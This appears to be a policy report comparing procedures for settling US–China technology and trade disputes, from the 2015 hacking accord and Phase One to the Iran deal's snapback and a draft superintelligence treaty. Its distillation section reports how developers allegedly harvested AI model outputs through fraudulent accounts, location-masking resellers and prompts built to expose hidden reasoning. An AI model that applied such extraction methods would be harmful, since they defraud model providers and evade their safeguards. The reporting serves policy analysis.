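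There is no clear public sign that the exchange outlived the Biden administration. Since 2025 Bessent and He Lifeng have led the main economic talks. ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that the two governments were due to continue discussing technology-transfer licensing after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, so some lower-level contact continues.

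### What such talks can do

Officials can explain a rule without offering to change it. For example, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance on its remote-access rule on 1 December 2026, including the 17 February 2027 deadline for some data centres already serving Chinese companies. A Chinese official could ask whether a company that has moved its head office to Singapore still counts as Chinese, and pass the answer on to companies. Washington would benefit too, because fewer companies would break the rule by mistake.

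Japan and China have gone slightly further. They held the second meeting of their export-control dialogue in Shanghai in May 2024, alongside a joint outreach event where companies could presumably hear both governments explain their rules, according to METI's *Second Meeting of the Japan-China Export Control Dialogue* (2024).

Talks can also correct a mistaken blacklisting. Suppose A blacklists a company in B because its name appears on a delivery note for diverted chips. B's company register shows that two firms with almost the same name share a building, and the blacklisted one sells dental equipment. B can hand over the registration papers without accepting that A had any right to blacklist its companies. A should still check the papers, since B might forge them to protect a smuggler.

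Finally, officials can notify the other side in advance. A call before the November 2026 chip rule would not have changed the rule, but US officials could have used it to tell Beijing whether Trump meant to abandon the truce.

Officials at this level cannot trade a rule away or decide whether it is legitimate. They can say exactly what their state forbids, but they should be careful about explaining how it catches offenders. If A tells B that two shipments to the same warehouse within a month trigger an investigation, smugglers may learn to split shipments between two warehouses.

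Governments also bargain over controls that they call non-negotiable. The day before the ministers announced their technical talks in November 2023, the Commerce Department removed a Chinese forensic science institute from the Entity List, where it had placed the institute in 2020 over alleged human-rights abuses in Xinjiang. American officials linked the removal to Chinese help against fentanyl. Trump later shelved the affiliates rule as part of the Busan settlement. Beijing could reasonably conclude that "not negotiable" means only that the official it is meeting lacks the authority to negotiate. It then has less reason to spend time correcting details with that official, because it can wait for a summit.

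### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

Export controls are public, but a government accused of theft usually denies it. Presidents Obama and Xi dealt with such an accusation in September 2015. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 with hacking American companies, and was preparing sanctions on Chinese firms.

In terms published by the White House on 25 September 2015, the United States and China each promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help their companies compete. Beijing could accept this without admitting to any past theft. The promise left both governments free to spy on each other for military and political purposes, and it did not cover private hackers whom no government supported.

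The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to requests for information and help concerning malicious activity online. Each would cooperate with the other's investigations as far as its own laws allowed, and report on progress. This was useful because a government could answer a question about a server on its territory while denying that it was behind the attack.

Ministers were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests. The US attorney general and homeland security secretary led the American delegation, and a minister-level official led the Chinese one. If a problem arose with a request, officials could take it to a more senior level through a hotline. The ministers met in December 2015 and twice in 2016. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced these meetings with a broader law-enforcement dialogue, which seems to have met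 only once.

### Whether the hacking stopped

The best-known evidence comes from *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. FireEye had seen these groups break into 262 networks since early 2013, including 182 in the United States. The number of active compromises fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

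A fall of more than 80% is hard to dismiss, but it does not directly measure compliance. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, largely through its products and its work for clients. It attributed them by comparing tools, methods and internet infrastructure, so a group that changed its tools might have dropped out of the count. The figures also included break-ins for any purpose, some of which the accord allowed.

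The timing is a more serious problem for anyone who credits the accord. FireEye dated the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. It suggested several other causes:

- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing hacking under tighter central control.
- His campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state resources to hack for private gain.
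- Public reports had exposed Chinese operations.
- Washington had brought criminal charges and threatened sanctions.

Some hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye thought the remaining groups were more focused and still successful. CrowdStrike, another American security company, said in October 2015 that it had detected attempts to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies since the accord. The first attempt it reported came a day after the accord.

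Later American findings were harsher. In November 2017 prosecutors unsealed charges against three men from a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, for hacking companies including Siemens between 2011 and 2017. The Justice Department said it had first asked Beijing for help and received no meaningful response. In December 2018 the department charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal data through companies that manage other firms' computers, and American officials said this broke the 2015 promise. China denied it. Britain, which had its own 2015 agreement with China, also said parts of the Chinese government were not keeping their commitments.

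No neutral body tested these findings, but hacking probably did decline between 2014 and 2016, and the accord probably formalised a change already under way. The decline did not last. A government that denies a theft can also ignore a request for help, as Washington says happened over Boyusec, though an ignored request is as easy to prove as a refused inspection. With regularly published counts of requests and answers, outsiders could have seen whether cooperation was fading before 2018.

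### The distillation accusations

In 2026 the argument moved to AI models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a different model on the answers, without breaking into a server or copying the first model's weights.

Some of this happens openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and described several in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They published their method, so they evidently did not consider it theft.

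American companies complain about collection on a much larger scale by users who hide their identities. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. An ordinary business customer could easily send that many, so a company has to look for patterns across accounts.

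The White House adopted the accusation in an April memo by Michael Kratsios. He argued that models built by distillation might lose ground as companies learned to detect and block it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three that Anthropic had accused. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies described fake accounts, resale services that hide a user's location, and prompts designed to expose a model's hidden reasoning. The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

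The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complained that the advisory provided no evidence, while The Next Web found it unusually specific. It is specific, but an outsider would need the accusing companies' logs to check its claims, and those companies compete with the firms they accuse.

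Beijing had made a counter-accusation in July, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The fullest Chinese version of the double-standard argument is Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built early models with data from OpenAI's GPT models, which shows that the practice was normal among Western academics too. Its other main example is the American coding company Cursor, which built a product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without at first saying so. This example is weaker because Moonshot had released that model for others to build on.

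The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering and data. If the American official is right, a ban would set China back a great deal, which makes Beijing less likely to agree to one.

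### Why no shared rule defines the offence

Distillation is not illegal in itself. The American agencies accept it as a legitimate technique, and Fudan University notes that courts have set no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems. The advisory, as quoted in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026), relies partly on such terms. But these are contracts between a company and its users, and the Chinese government is not a party to them.

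The 2015 promise does not clearly apply either. It covers only theft, and only when a government carried out the theft or knowingly supported it. Even if every claim in the advisory is true, a government that was "likely" aware of a company's conduct did not necessarily support it.

The two governments did at least discuss the subject at the July meetings in Chengdu, where American officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection could amount to theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against real intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, so a clearer rule might be welcome in China too.

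The best place to start is probably with how someone gained access, because the two governments will struggle to agree on what a developer may do with the answers. Anthropic says that illicit operations can involve stolen payment cards and login details, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Beijing could act against a stolen card without accepting Washington's view of distillation. The 2015 accord could be adapted as follows:

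| 2015 accord | Version for distillation |
|---|---|
| Neither government conducts or knowingly supports commercial hacking. | Neither government conducts or knowingly supports the use of stolen cards or passwords to collect a model's outputs. |
| Each gives timely answers to requests for help. | Each answers within 30 days a request that lists accounts, times and payment details. |
| Ministers review the answers twice a year. | Ministers do the same and publish the number of requests and answers. |
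| Officials use a hotline when a request goes badly. | Each side names an official to call when an answer is late. |

Suppose A sends B 40 requests in six months and B answers 31 on time. Ministers can ask about the other nine without agreeing on whether anyone stole anything. A would learn which accounts shared an owner, and B could point out cases where A's company had blocked an innocent customer.

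Washington would want the rule to cover false names as well, since most of the accusations involve fake accounts. The leading American companies do not offer their models in mainland China, so developers there often have to disguise their location to use them. Beijing could fairly object that banning such disguises would make it enforce an American restriction. A rule limited to stolen credentials would avoid this problem but leave out much of what Washington complains about.

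If A answers a request by listing every account its company has caught, B's developers can also work out which ones the company missed. To make this harder, A could list only some of the accounts it caught.

American agencies have suggested a remedy that needs no cooperation, advising companies to subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation, without telling those customers. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers and have no way to know. That customer could not complain, and B's government could not correct the mistake on its behalf.

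### Nexperia and the limits of improvised talks

The Netherlands and China had no standing procedure when they fell out over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that the Chinese company Wingtech has owned since 2019. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its headquarters supplied wafers to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which packaged and tested the chips. Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from that plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

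The dispute between the Netherlands and China over the chipmaker Nexperia began partly with the United States, which put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. American officials later warned the Dutch that more restrictions were likely unless Nexperia removed its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, according to Jacobs in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took the final say over the company's decisions, citing security of supply. In October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang after claims of mismanagement, and China blocked exports from Nexperia's Dongguan plant. Honda had to halt production of some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

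China and the Netherlands reversed their measures fairly quickly. China lifted its block after Trump and Xi met in Busan in late October, which gave Dutch industry relief even though the Netherlands was not at the meeting. A Dutch delegation travelled to Beijing in November, and Karremans then gave up his powers as a "show of goodwill", about seven weeks after he took them.

The court's separate measures remained in force after this, although some reports said the company had been handed back. Nexperia's headquarters and its Chinese unit kept quarrelling, and each looked for ways to operate without the other. Headquarters expanded its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, while the Chinese unit sought other wafer suppliers, according to The Business Times' *Europe and China’s feud over chips is reaching a breaking point*. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation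 into how the company had been run.

The governments met again in July. China's Commerce Ministry said they agreed to create favourable conditions for the companies to settle the matter themselves (quoted in Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). This returned the problem to companies that were already fighting each other in court.

By November courts in the two countries were issuing conflicting orders. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) describes a lawsuit in Dongguan in which Wingtech demanded either an end to the Amsterdam court's investigation or all of Nexperia's shares free of charge. On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw those claims within seven days and barred it from using an earlier Dongguan ruling to stop Nexperia selling assets. According to Wingtech, most of the obligations carry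 a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million each. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

As of early December 2026, the dispute is unresolved and Nexperia has in practice split. Wingtech controls the Chinese operations, while officials appointed by the Amsterdam court oversee the rest and are sounding out investors. Wingtech says these officials proposed dividing the company, but they deny planning to do so. Nexperia has reported one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, largely because it lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The losses equal more than half of that year's revenue.

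The delegations could reverse the ministers' actions, but they could not tell two sets of judges how to rule or make the two halves of the company trust each other. Delay also gave the halves less reason to settle, because each needed the other less once it had found new suppliers or factories.

An arrangement made before 2025 might have helped most in the first few days. The Dutch government could have promised to tell Beijing before taking control of a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and both governments could have promised to keep wafers and finished chips moving for 60 days while they talked. The Dutch government might have feared that advance notice would let the owner move money or designs abroad. It could have addressed that risk by freezing such transfers when it gave notice, then waited to decide who should run the company until the two governments had met.

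## Settling a dispute by fixed steps and remedies

The Dutch and Chinese governments negotiated over Nexperia without a deadline or an agreed penalty. Some governments have written both into their agreements, so a complaint goes through fixed steps and the injured side knows what it may do if talks fail. The United States and China signed an agreement of this kind in January 2020, after almost two years of rising tariffs.

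### Phase One, from complaint to penalty

In the Phase One trade deal, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, above 2017 levels. It also promised changes to its rules on intellectual property, farm imports and finance. Chapter 7 of the *Economic and Trade Agreement* (2020) sets out what either government could do if it thought the other was breaking the deal. In *The importance of dispute resolution in China-U.S. phase one deal* (2020), China's state broadcaster CGTN presented the chapter as a way to prevent another trade war and pointed out that no third party would help settle disputes.

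Each government set up a dispute office. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened the American one in February 2020 and gave companies a telephone number for complaints. Designated officials from the two offices were to meet every month, the heads of the offices every quarter, and the lead ministers every six months.

A government with a suspicion could begin by asking for information. The other government had 15 working days to reply in writing. If it could not supply the information in time, it had to explain why and give a date when it would. It did not have to hand over confidential information, which in a dispute over chips would probably include most customer records.

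A formal complaint, which the agreement calls an appeal, went through these steps:

1. The complaining government sends a written appeal to the other's dispute office. Both sides keep it confidential.
2. The accused government has 10 working days to assess the complaint. The designated officials then consult, and have until day 21 to settle it.
3. A deputy US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice minister have until day 45.
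4. The complaining government may then ask for a meeting between the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier, who must meet within 30 days of the request.
5. If they fail, the two governments hold "expedited consultations" on how to respond to the complaining side's losses.
6. If they still disagree, the complaining government may suspend one of its own obligations or impose another proportionate measure.

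The ministers would therefore meet by day 75 if the complaining government asked for a meeting on day 45. The consultations in step 5 have no time limit, so the accused government could try to prolong them. In an urgent case, either lead minister could skip the lower levels and ask for a meeting within 30 days. If the two sides could not schedule the meeting in time, the complaining government could act without it.

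The 10 working days follow the accused government's official calendar, but the 21 days include weekends and holidays. An appeal that reached Beijing just before a week-long holiday could therefore spend most of the 21 days in assessment.

In the last step, the accused government can call an urgent meeting of ministers before the penalty takes effect. If it believes the other side acted in good faith, it cannot retaliate or challenge the penalty. If it believes the other side acted in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the whole agreement. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020) called this a new kind of "unilateral" dispute resolution.

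The rule was meant to stop a penalty from leading to a counter-penalty. But the complaining government decides what is proportionate, and the accused government decides whether the other acted in good faith. China would hardly give up the entire deal over a slightly excessive tariff on washing machines, so the complaining side has some room to impose a penalty that is larger than proportionate.

### Why Washington did not use it

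Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that China bought only 58% of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021, and none of the extra $200 billion. Neither government is known to have filed an appeal about this, although the confidentiality rule could have kept an appeal from becoming public.

The pandemic is part of the explanation, because it reached the United States within weeks of the signing and stopped most Chinese tourists and students from travelling there. Chapter 7 required the two governments to consult if an unforeseeable event delayed either side's compliance. China's State Council Information Office (2025) later wrote that China had "upheld the spirit of contract" and tried to overcome adverse factors. The United States could have answered that many targets were unachievable even without the pandemic, but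 it had negotiated those targets itself.

The penalty was also unattractive to Washington. The United States already had tariffs on most Chinese imports, and adding more would have raised costs for American companies. A large penalty might have led Beijing to withdraw from the agreement, and Washington would then have lost the new rules on farm imports and intellectual property. The full two-year shortfall also became clear only after the purchase period had ended.

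The Biden administration doubted that any formal process would change China's conduct. *Small Steps Toward the Next Phase of U.S.-China Trade Relations* describes US Trade Representative Katherine Tai's view that years of dialogue and cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO) had both failed to produce "meaningful reforms". She raised China's missing purchases with Beijing but did not impose a formal penalty for them.

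Washington returned to Phase One in October 2025, shortly before the Busan summit, when USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into China's compliance. Section 301, the American law President Trump had used to impose tariffs in 2018, lets Washington investigate and set the penalty by itself. A government that can impose the same tariff on its own has little reason to go through 75 days of meetings first, unless the agreed procedure offers something extra. Phase One offered a promise that the other side would not retaliate, but American officials apparently did not think it was worth much.

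### The US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement

The United States penalised a partner, Japan, over a chip agreement in the 1980s. Japanese companies had taken most of the market for memory chips, and American rivals accused them of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. In September 1986 the two governments signed an agreement on prices and on foreign companies' access to the Japanese market.

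The price rules depended on production cost data that Japanese manufacturers gave to the US Commerce Department, which used it to calculate a minimum "fair market value" for each company's chips. A company that sold below its minimum in the United States risked a dumping duty. Japan's trade ministry also monitored the prices Japanese companies charged for chips in other countries, to stop them from moving their cheap sales there.

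Market access caused more argument because the two sides had a precise figure but had not agreed on whether Japan was obliged to reach it. In a confidential side letter, Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. Their share at the time was roughly 10%. American officials treated the figure as a promise, while Japanese officials said they had only acknowledged a hope.

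In March 1987 President Reagan announced that Japan was not keeping the agreement. From 17 April the United States charged 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods a year, including certain computers, colour televisions and power tools. It linked $135 million to dumping in other countries and $165 million to market access. As prices in those countries recovered, it lifted the dumping tariffs in two steps, on $51 million of goods in June and $84 million in November. The market-access tariffs stayed until a new agreement in 1991, which mentioned the 20% figure openly. Foreign companies' market share passed 20% in the last quarter of 1992.

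The penalty worked fairly well as a bargaining tool. Japan could see how much of it was tied to each complaint, and it recovered part of its trade when its companies changed their prices. The tariffs don't fully explain the 20%, however, because American chipmakers also improved their products and worked more closely with Japanese customers.

The agreement also raised the price of memory chips for American computer makers. The European Community complained to the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, that Japan was keeping chip prices up in Europe without Europe's consent. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan's monitoring had become an unlawful restriction on exports. If the United States and China agreed on how to police chips in Malaysia, Malaysia might object in the same way.

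Japan did not retaliate, and its reasons would not apply to China. American forces protected Japan, and the United States was its largest export market. Japan could lose some television sales without fearing that the United States wanted to weaken the Japanese army. China does fear that chip controls are meant to weaken its army, and it can respond by withholding rare earths. A Chinese chipmaker would also be unlikely to give its production costs to the US Commerce Department today.

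### China's case at the World Trade Organization

Washington acted as judge in its own dispute with Japan. The WTO was supposed to prevent this by giving disputes to independent panels, and China challenged the American chip controls there on 12 December 2022, in case DS615. According to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China claimed that the controls broke four WTO agreements, on goods, investment, intellectual property and services.

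The main claims are based on WTO members' promises to give one another the trade advantages they give to any other country, and not to ban or restrict exports except in certain cases. The American rules restrict exports and single out China. *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reported China's argument that Washington was stretching the idea of national security too far.

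Washington relies on the WTO's security exception. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in three kinds of situation:

- the action concerns nuclear materials
- it concerns arms, or other goods that supply a military
- the member takes it in wartime or another emergency in international relations

The main question is who decides whether the national security exception applies. In a letter accepting Taiwan's request to join the talks, the American ambassador Pagán (2023) wrote that national security issues are "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement". On this view, a member only has to invoke the exception for it to apply. WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's use of the exception against Ukraine, but only after checking for itself that an emergency existed.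 Three days before China filed its case, other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

The wording supports the panels' reading, because the three situations would mean little if a member could simply declare that one existed. But a panel would have trouble judging chip controls without seeing American intelligence about Chinese weapons. Chips that a military can use may fit the second situation better than steel fitted the third.

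Even if China won before a WTO panel, it would probably gain nothing enforceable. The losing member can appeal, which prevents the panel's report from taking effect until the Appellate Body rules. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of members. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* lists the American objections, including that the body missed deadlines and treated its own past decisions as binding. At the end of 2022, appeals in 25 disputes were pending (WTO 2023).

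The problem has continued. In February 2026 the United States appealed a panel report in China's case against American clean-energy tax credits, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). In April the United States again opposed filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

As of early December 2026, USTR still lists DS615 as pending. The latest filings on the case's page, from February 2023, answer requests from Taiwan and Russia to join the talks. WTO rules let a complaining member ask for a panel after 60 days of consultations, so China could have asked for one since February 2023. Leaving the case open keeps China's formal objection on record without risking a ruling that might also limit its own controls on rare earths.

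### Approving sensitive sales to Iran

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 combined a way to approve sensitive sales with a way to punish a breach. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return other governments lifted sanctions. The participants formed a Joint Commission, whose members were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union's foreign policy chief.

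Iran could still buy dual-use goods that might help a nuclear programme, such as special valves and measuring equipment, but sellers had to use a "procurement channel". King's College London's *The Iranian Nuclear Procurement Channel* explains that the channel was meant to stop Iran from diverting such goods to a secret programme or stockpiling them.

The exporter's government sent a proposal to the UN Security Council, which forwarded it to a working group of the Joint Commission. The European External Action Service's *Annex IV* required the proposal to identify the item, seller, buyer, end use and location, and to include a certificate signed by an Iranian authority. Iran sat on the working group, so it helped review its own purchases.

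Members had 20 working days to state a position, and the group had 30 to decide. If nobody had objected by then, it recommended approval, so a ministry could not block a sale by failing to reply. If a member objected, two members could refer the proposal to the Joint Commission, which had 10 working days to approve it by consensus. The Security Council made the final decision.

After the sale, Iran had to let the exporting state verify how the buyer used most dual-use items. The Joint Commission could send experts to help. For items made specially for nuclear use, Iran had to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This right to verify would be very useful to a government that licenses AI chips.

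The channel started slowly, with 16 proposals by mid-June 2017, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*. Activity increased the following year. UN Security Council (2018) counted 13 proposals in its report covering the period to mid-2018. The group recommended 8 for approval, sponsors withdrew 2, and 3 were still under review.

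The United States then left the deal in May 2018. The working group carried on without it, but companies that traded with Iran now risked American sanctions, and hardly anyone wanted to sell through the group's procedure. By May 2025 the group had met 99 times and had no proposals to review, according to *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (Sekeris, 2025).

### Snapback and its use in 2025

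Any participant that believed another was breaking the deal could refer the matter to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers then had another 15 days to try. A three-member advisory board could also give a non-binding opinion within 15 days, either alongside the ministers' review or instead of it. Each side appointed one member, and the third was independent. The commission then had up to 5 days to consider the opinion.

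After 35 days, a dissatisfied participant could stop keeping some or all of its commitments if it considered the breach significant. It could also notify the Security Council and start snapback, a procedure that restored the lifted UN sanctions unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but under snapback the Security Council would vote on a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief, so the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, presumably because Iran would not have received relief otherwise.

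The participants could extend the time limits by consensus, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back* notes that the deal set no limit on the number or length of extensions. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 14 January 2020, after Iran had exceeded several nuclear limits. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the discussion period was left open indefinitely on 4 February. Iran later filed its own complaint against the three, according to Crowell & Moring's *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution Mechanism Under JCPOA*.

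The Trump administration tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020. Most other Security Council members said the United States could not use the procedures of a nuclear deal it had left, and they refused to treat the sanctions as restored.

The three European governments gave their own notice on 28 August 2025. They were under time pressure because the right to use snapback would end on 18 October. Britain said it had offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. On 19 September four Council members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. A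 second resolution to extend the relief failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

The governments disagreed about whether this was lawful. Britain argued that a notification from a participant was enough to start the process. Russia said the Europeans had no legal or procedural grounds to start it and accused them of breaking the deal themselves. China blamed the American withdrawal, which it said had left Iran "no choice" but to reduce its compliance. The deal required a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to use the dispute steps. The Europeans had started those steps in 2020, but people can reasonably disagree about whether five years of open-ended discussion completed them.

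Snapback therefore imposed a penalty on schedule, but the parties still disagreed about who had broken the deal. The remedy was also all-or-nothing, since it restored six old Security Council resolutions together, and Iran had warned in the deal that it would treat this as grounds to stop complying. That probably helps explain why the Europeans waited so long. By the time they used it, the United States had been out of the deal for seven years, and Israel and Iran had fought a 12-day war.

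### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The Iran deal gave governments about two months to resolve a dispute because building a nuclear weapon takes time. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, want a much faster procedure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans, which the researchers think could cause human extinction. They accept that governments currently lack the will to sign the treaty.

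The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty with the help of a technical body.

The thresholds help to explain the hurry. An H200 chip might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. The time that a group of *n* such chips needs for a run of *C* operations is:

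*C* ÷ (*n* × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

Sixteen chips would take about 18 days to reach the 10²² threshold and about five years to reach the 10²⁴ threshold. The 400 missing chips would reach the first in about 17 hours and the second in about 72 days.

The draft therefore gives a government that receives a complaint hours to acknowledge it and days to explain itself. If the explanation is not good enough, the Executive Council can take up the case, and inspectors can go to the suspected site at short notice.

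The treaty would normally rely on pressure such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, its article on "protective actions" would let a state sabotage, seize or destroy computers it believes are being used to build superintelligence. Other parties would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the treaty's conditions. Phase One contains a similar promise about tariffs, but a government would find the treaty's promise far harder to keep after an attack on its territory.

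Scher and colleagues would answer that if superintelligence threatened everyone, waiting for a full hearing could be fatal. Anyone who shares their estimate of the danger has good reason to accept a fast procedure despite a high risk of error. Someone who thinks the danger is small or distant will worry more that a state might bomb a data centre because of faulty intelligence.

If the United States accused China, the Council's two original members would be the accuser and the accused, so they would be unlikely to agree on a finding. The United States would then have to decide alone whether to act. Adding members might help, but Scher and colleagues want a small Council so that it can respond quickly.

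### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Who decides | Deadline | Evidence | Remedy | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase One | The two governments, then the complaining one | Ministers meet by about day 75, followed by talks with no limit | Whatever the two choose to share | Suspended obligation or other proportionate measure | No known appeal over missing purchases |
| US–Japan agreement | The US government | Five years for the disputed 20% share | Companies' costs, prices and market shares | 100% tariffs on $300 million of goods | The US lifted the tariffs in stages by 1991 |
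| WTO | An independent panel, then an appeal body | 60 days of talks before a panel, then often years | Written arguments and documents | Trade retaliation up to an approved amount | DS615 pending, and no working appeal body |
| Iran deal | The Joint Commission, then a Security Council vote | 35 days, then 30 more | Inspectors' reports and end-use checks | Return of UN sanctions | Sanctions returned in 2025, but Russia, China and Iran objected |
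| MIRI draft | The Executive Council, or one state in an emergency | Hours to acknowledge, days to explain | Inspections, chip monitoring and intelligence | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | No state has adopted it |

A government that complains about a rival wants a quick decision, reliable evidence and a penalty the other side will accept. None of these procedures provided all three. The WTO's procedure has the most independent judges but has become the slowest. Snapback was quick once the Europeans used it, but much of the disagreement in the Council was about whether they had the right to use it.

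### The 400 chips under two procedures

Suppose State A and State B have copied the rules of either Phase One or the Iran deal. On day 0, A formally complains that 400 of the 10,000 chips it licensed have gone to a military laboratory.

| Day | Phase One rules | Iran deal rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A sends its appeal to B's dispute office. | A refers the case to a joint commission and asks for an urgent meeting. |
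| 3 | B is assessing the appeal. | The commission must have met. |
| 15 | B has finished its assessment, and officials are consulting. | The commission's time runs out. Ministers and a three-member board take over. |
| 30 | A deputy minister from each side is handling the case. | The board gives its opinion. |
| 35 | The deputies are still talking. | A may suspend its commitments or start snapback. |
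| 45 | The deputies fail, and A asks for a meeting of ministers. | The vote on snapback is pending. |
| 65 | The ministers may not have met yet. | The old restrictions return unless there is a decision to keep them lifted. |
| 75 | The ministers must have met. They now discuss A's losses. | The restrictions are in force. |

Under Phase One rules, A has no right to visit the site. A can ask for records, but B may withhold confidential ones. B also assesses the complaint against itself, so the first 15 days may produce little more than a denial. START's urgent procedure at least let the complaining state propose a visit with its first message.

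A would then have to put a value on its losses. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 400 chips would be worth $12.5 million. But B's company has already paid for the chips, and A is worried that they might be used for military work. A more sensible response would be to withhold further chips from that company until someone accounts for the missing ones. If B accepted that A was acting in good faith, B could not retaliate.

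The Iran deal's rules help A before the dispute starts. An authority in B would have signed a certificate naming the end use and location, and A could ask to verify both. A refusal would itself be a breach that A could easily prove. The advisory board would also give an outside opinion by day 30, less than halfway through the 72 days the laboratory would need for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. Under Phase One rules, the ministers might not meet until after that run had finished.

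Snapback is harder to apply to A and B because it requires a vote, and they have no Security Council above them to hold one. If both had to agree to continue A's sales, A could restore the old ban by voting no, which it could probably have done under its own law. The procedure would still give B 30 days' warning and a last chance to present the chips. They could also invite other chip-producing states to vote, but B would object if most of them were A's allies.

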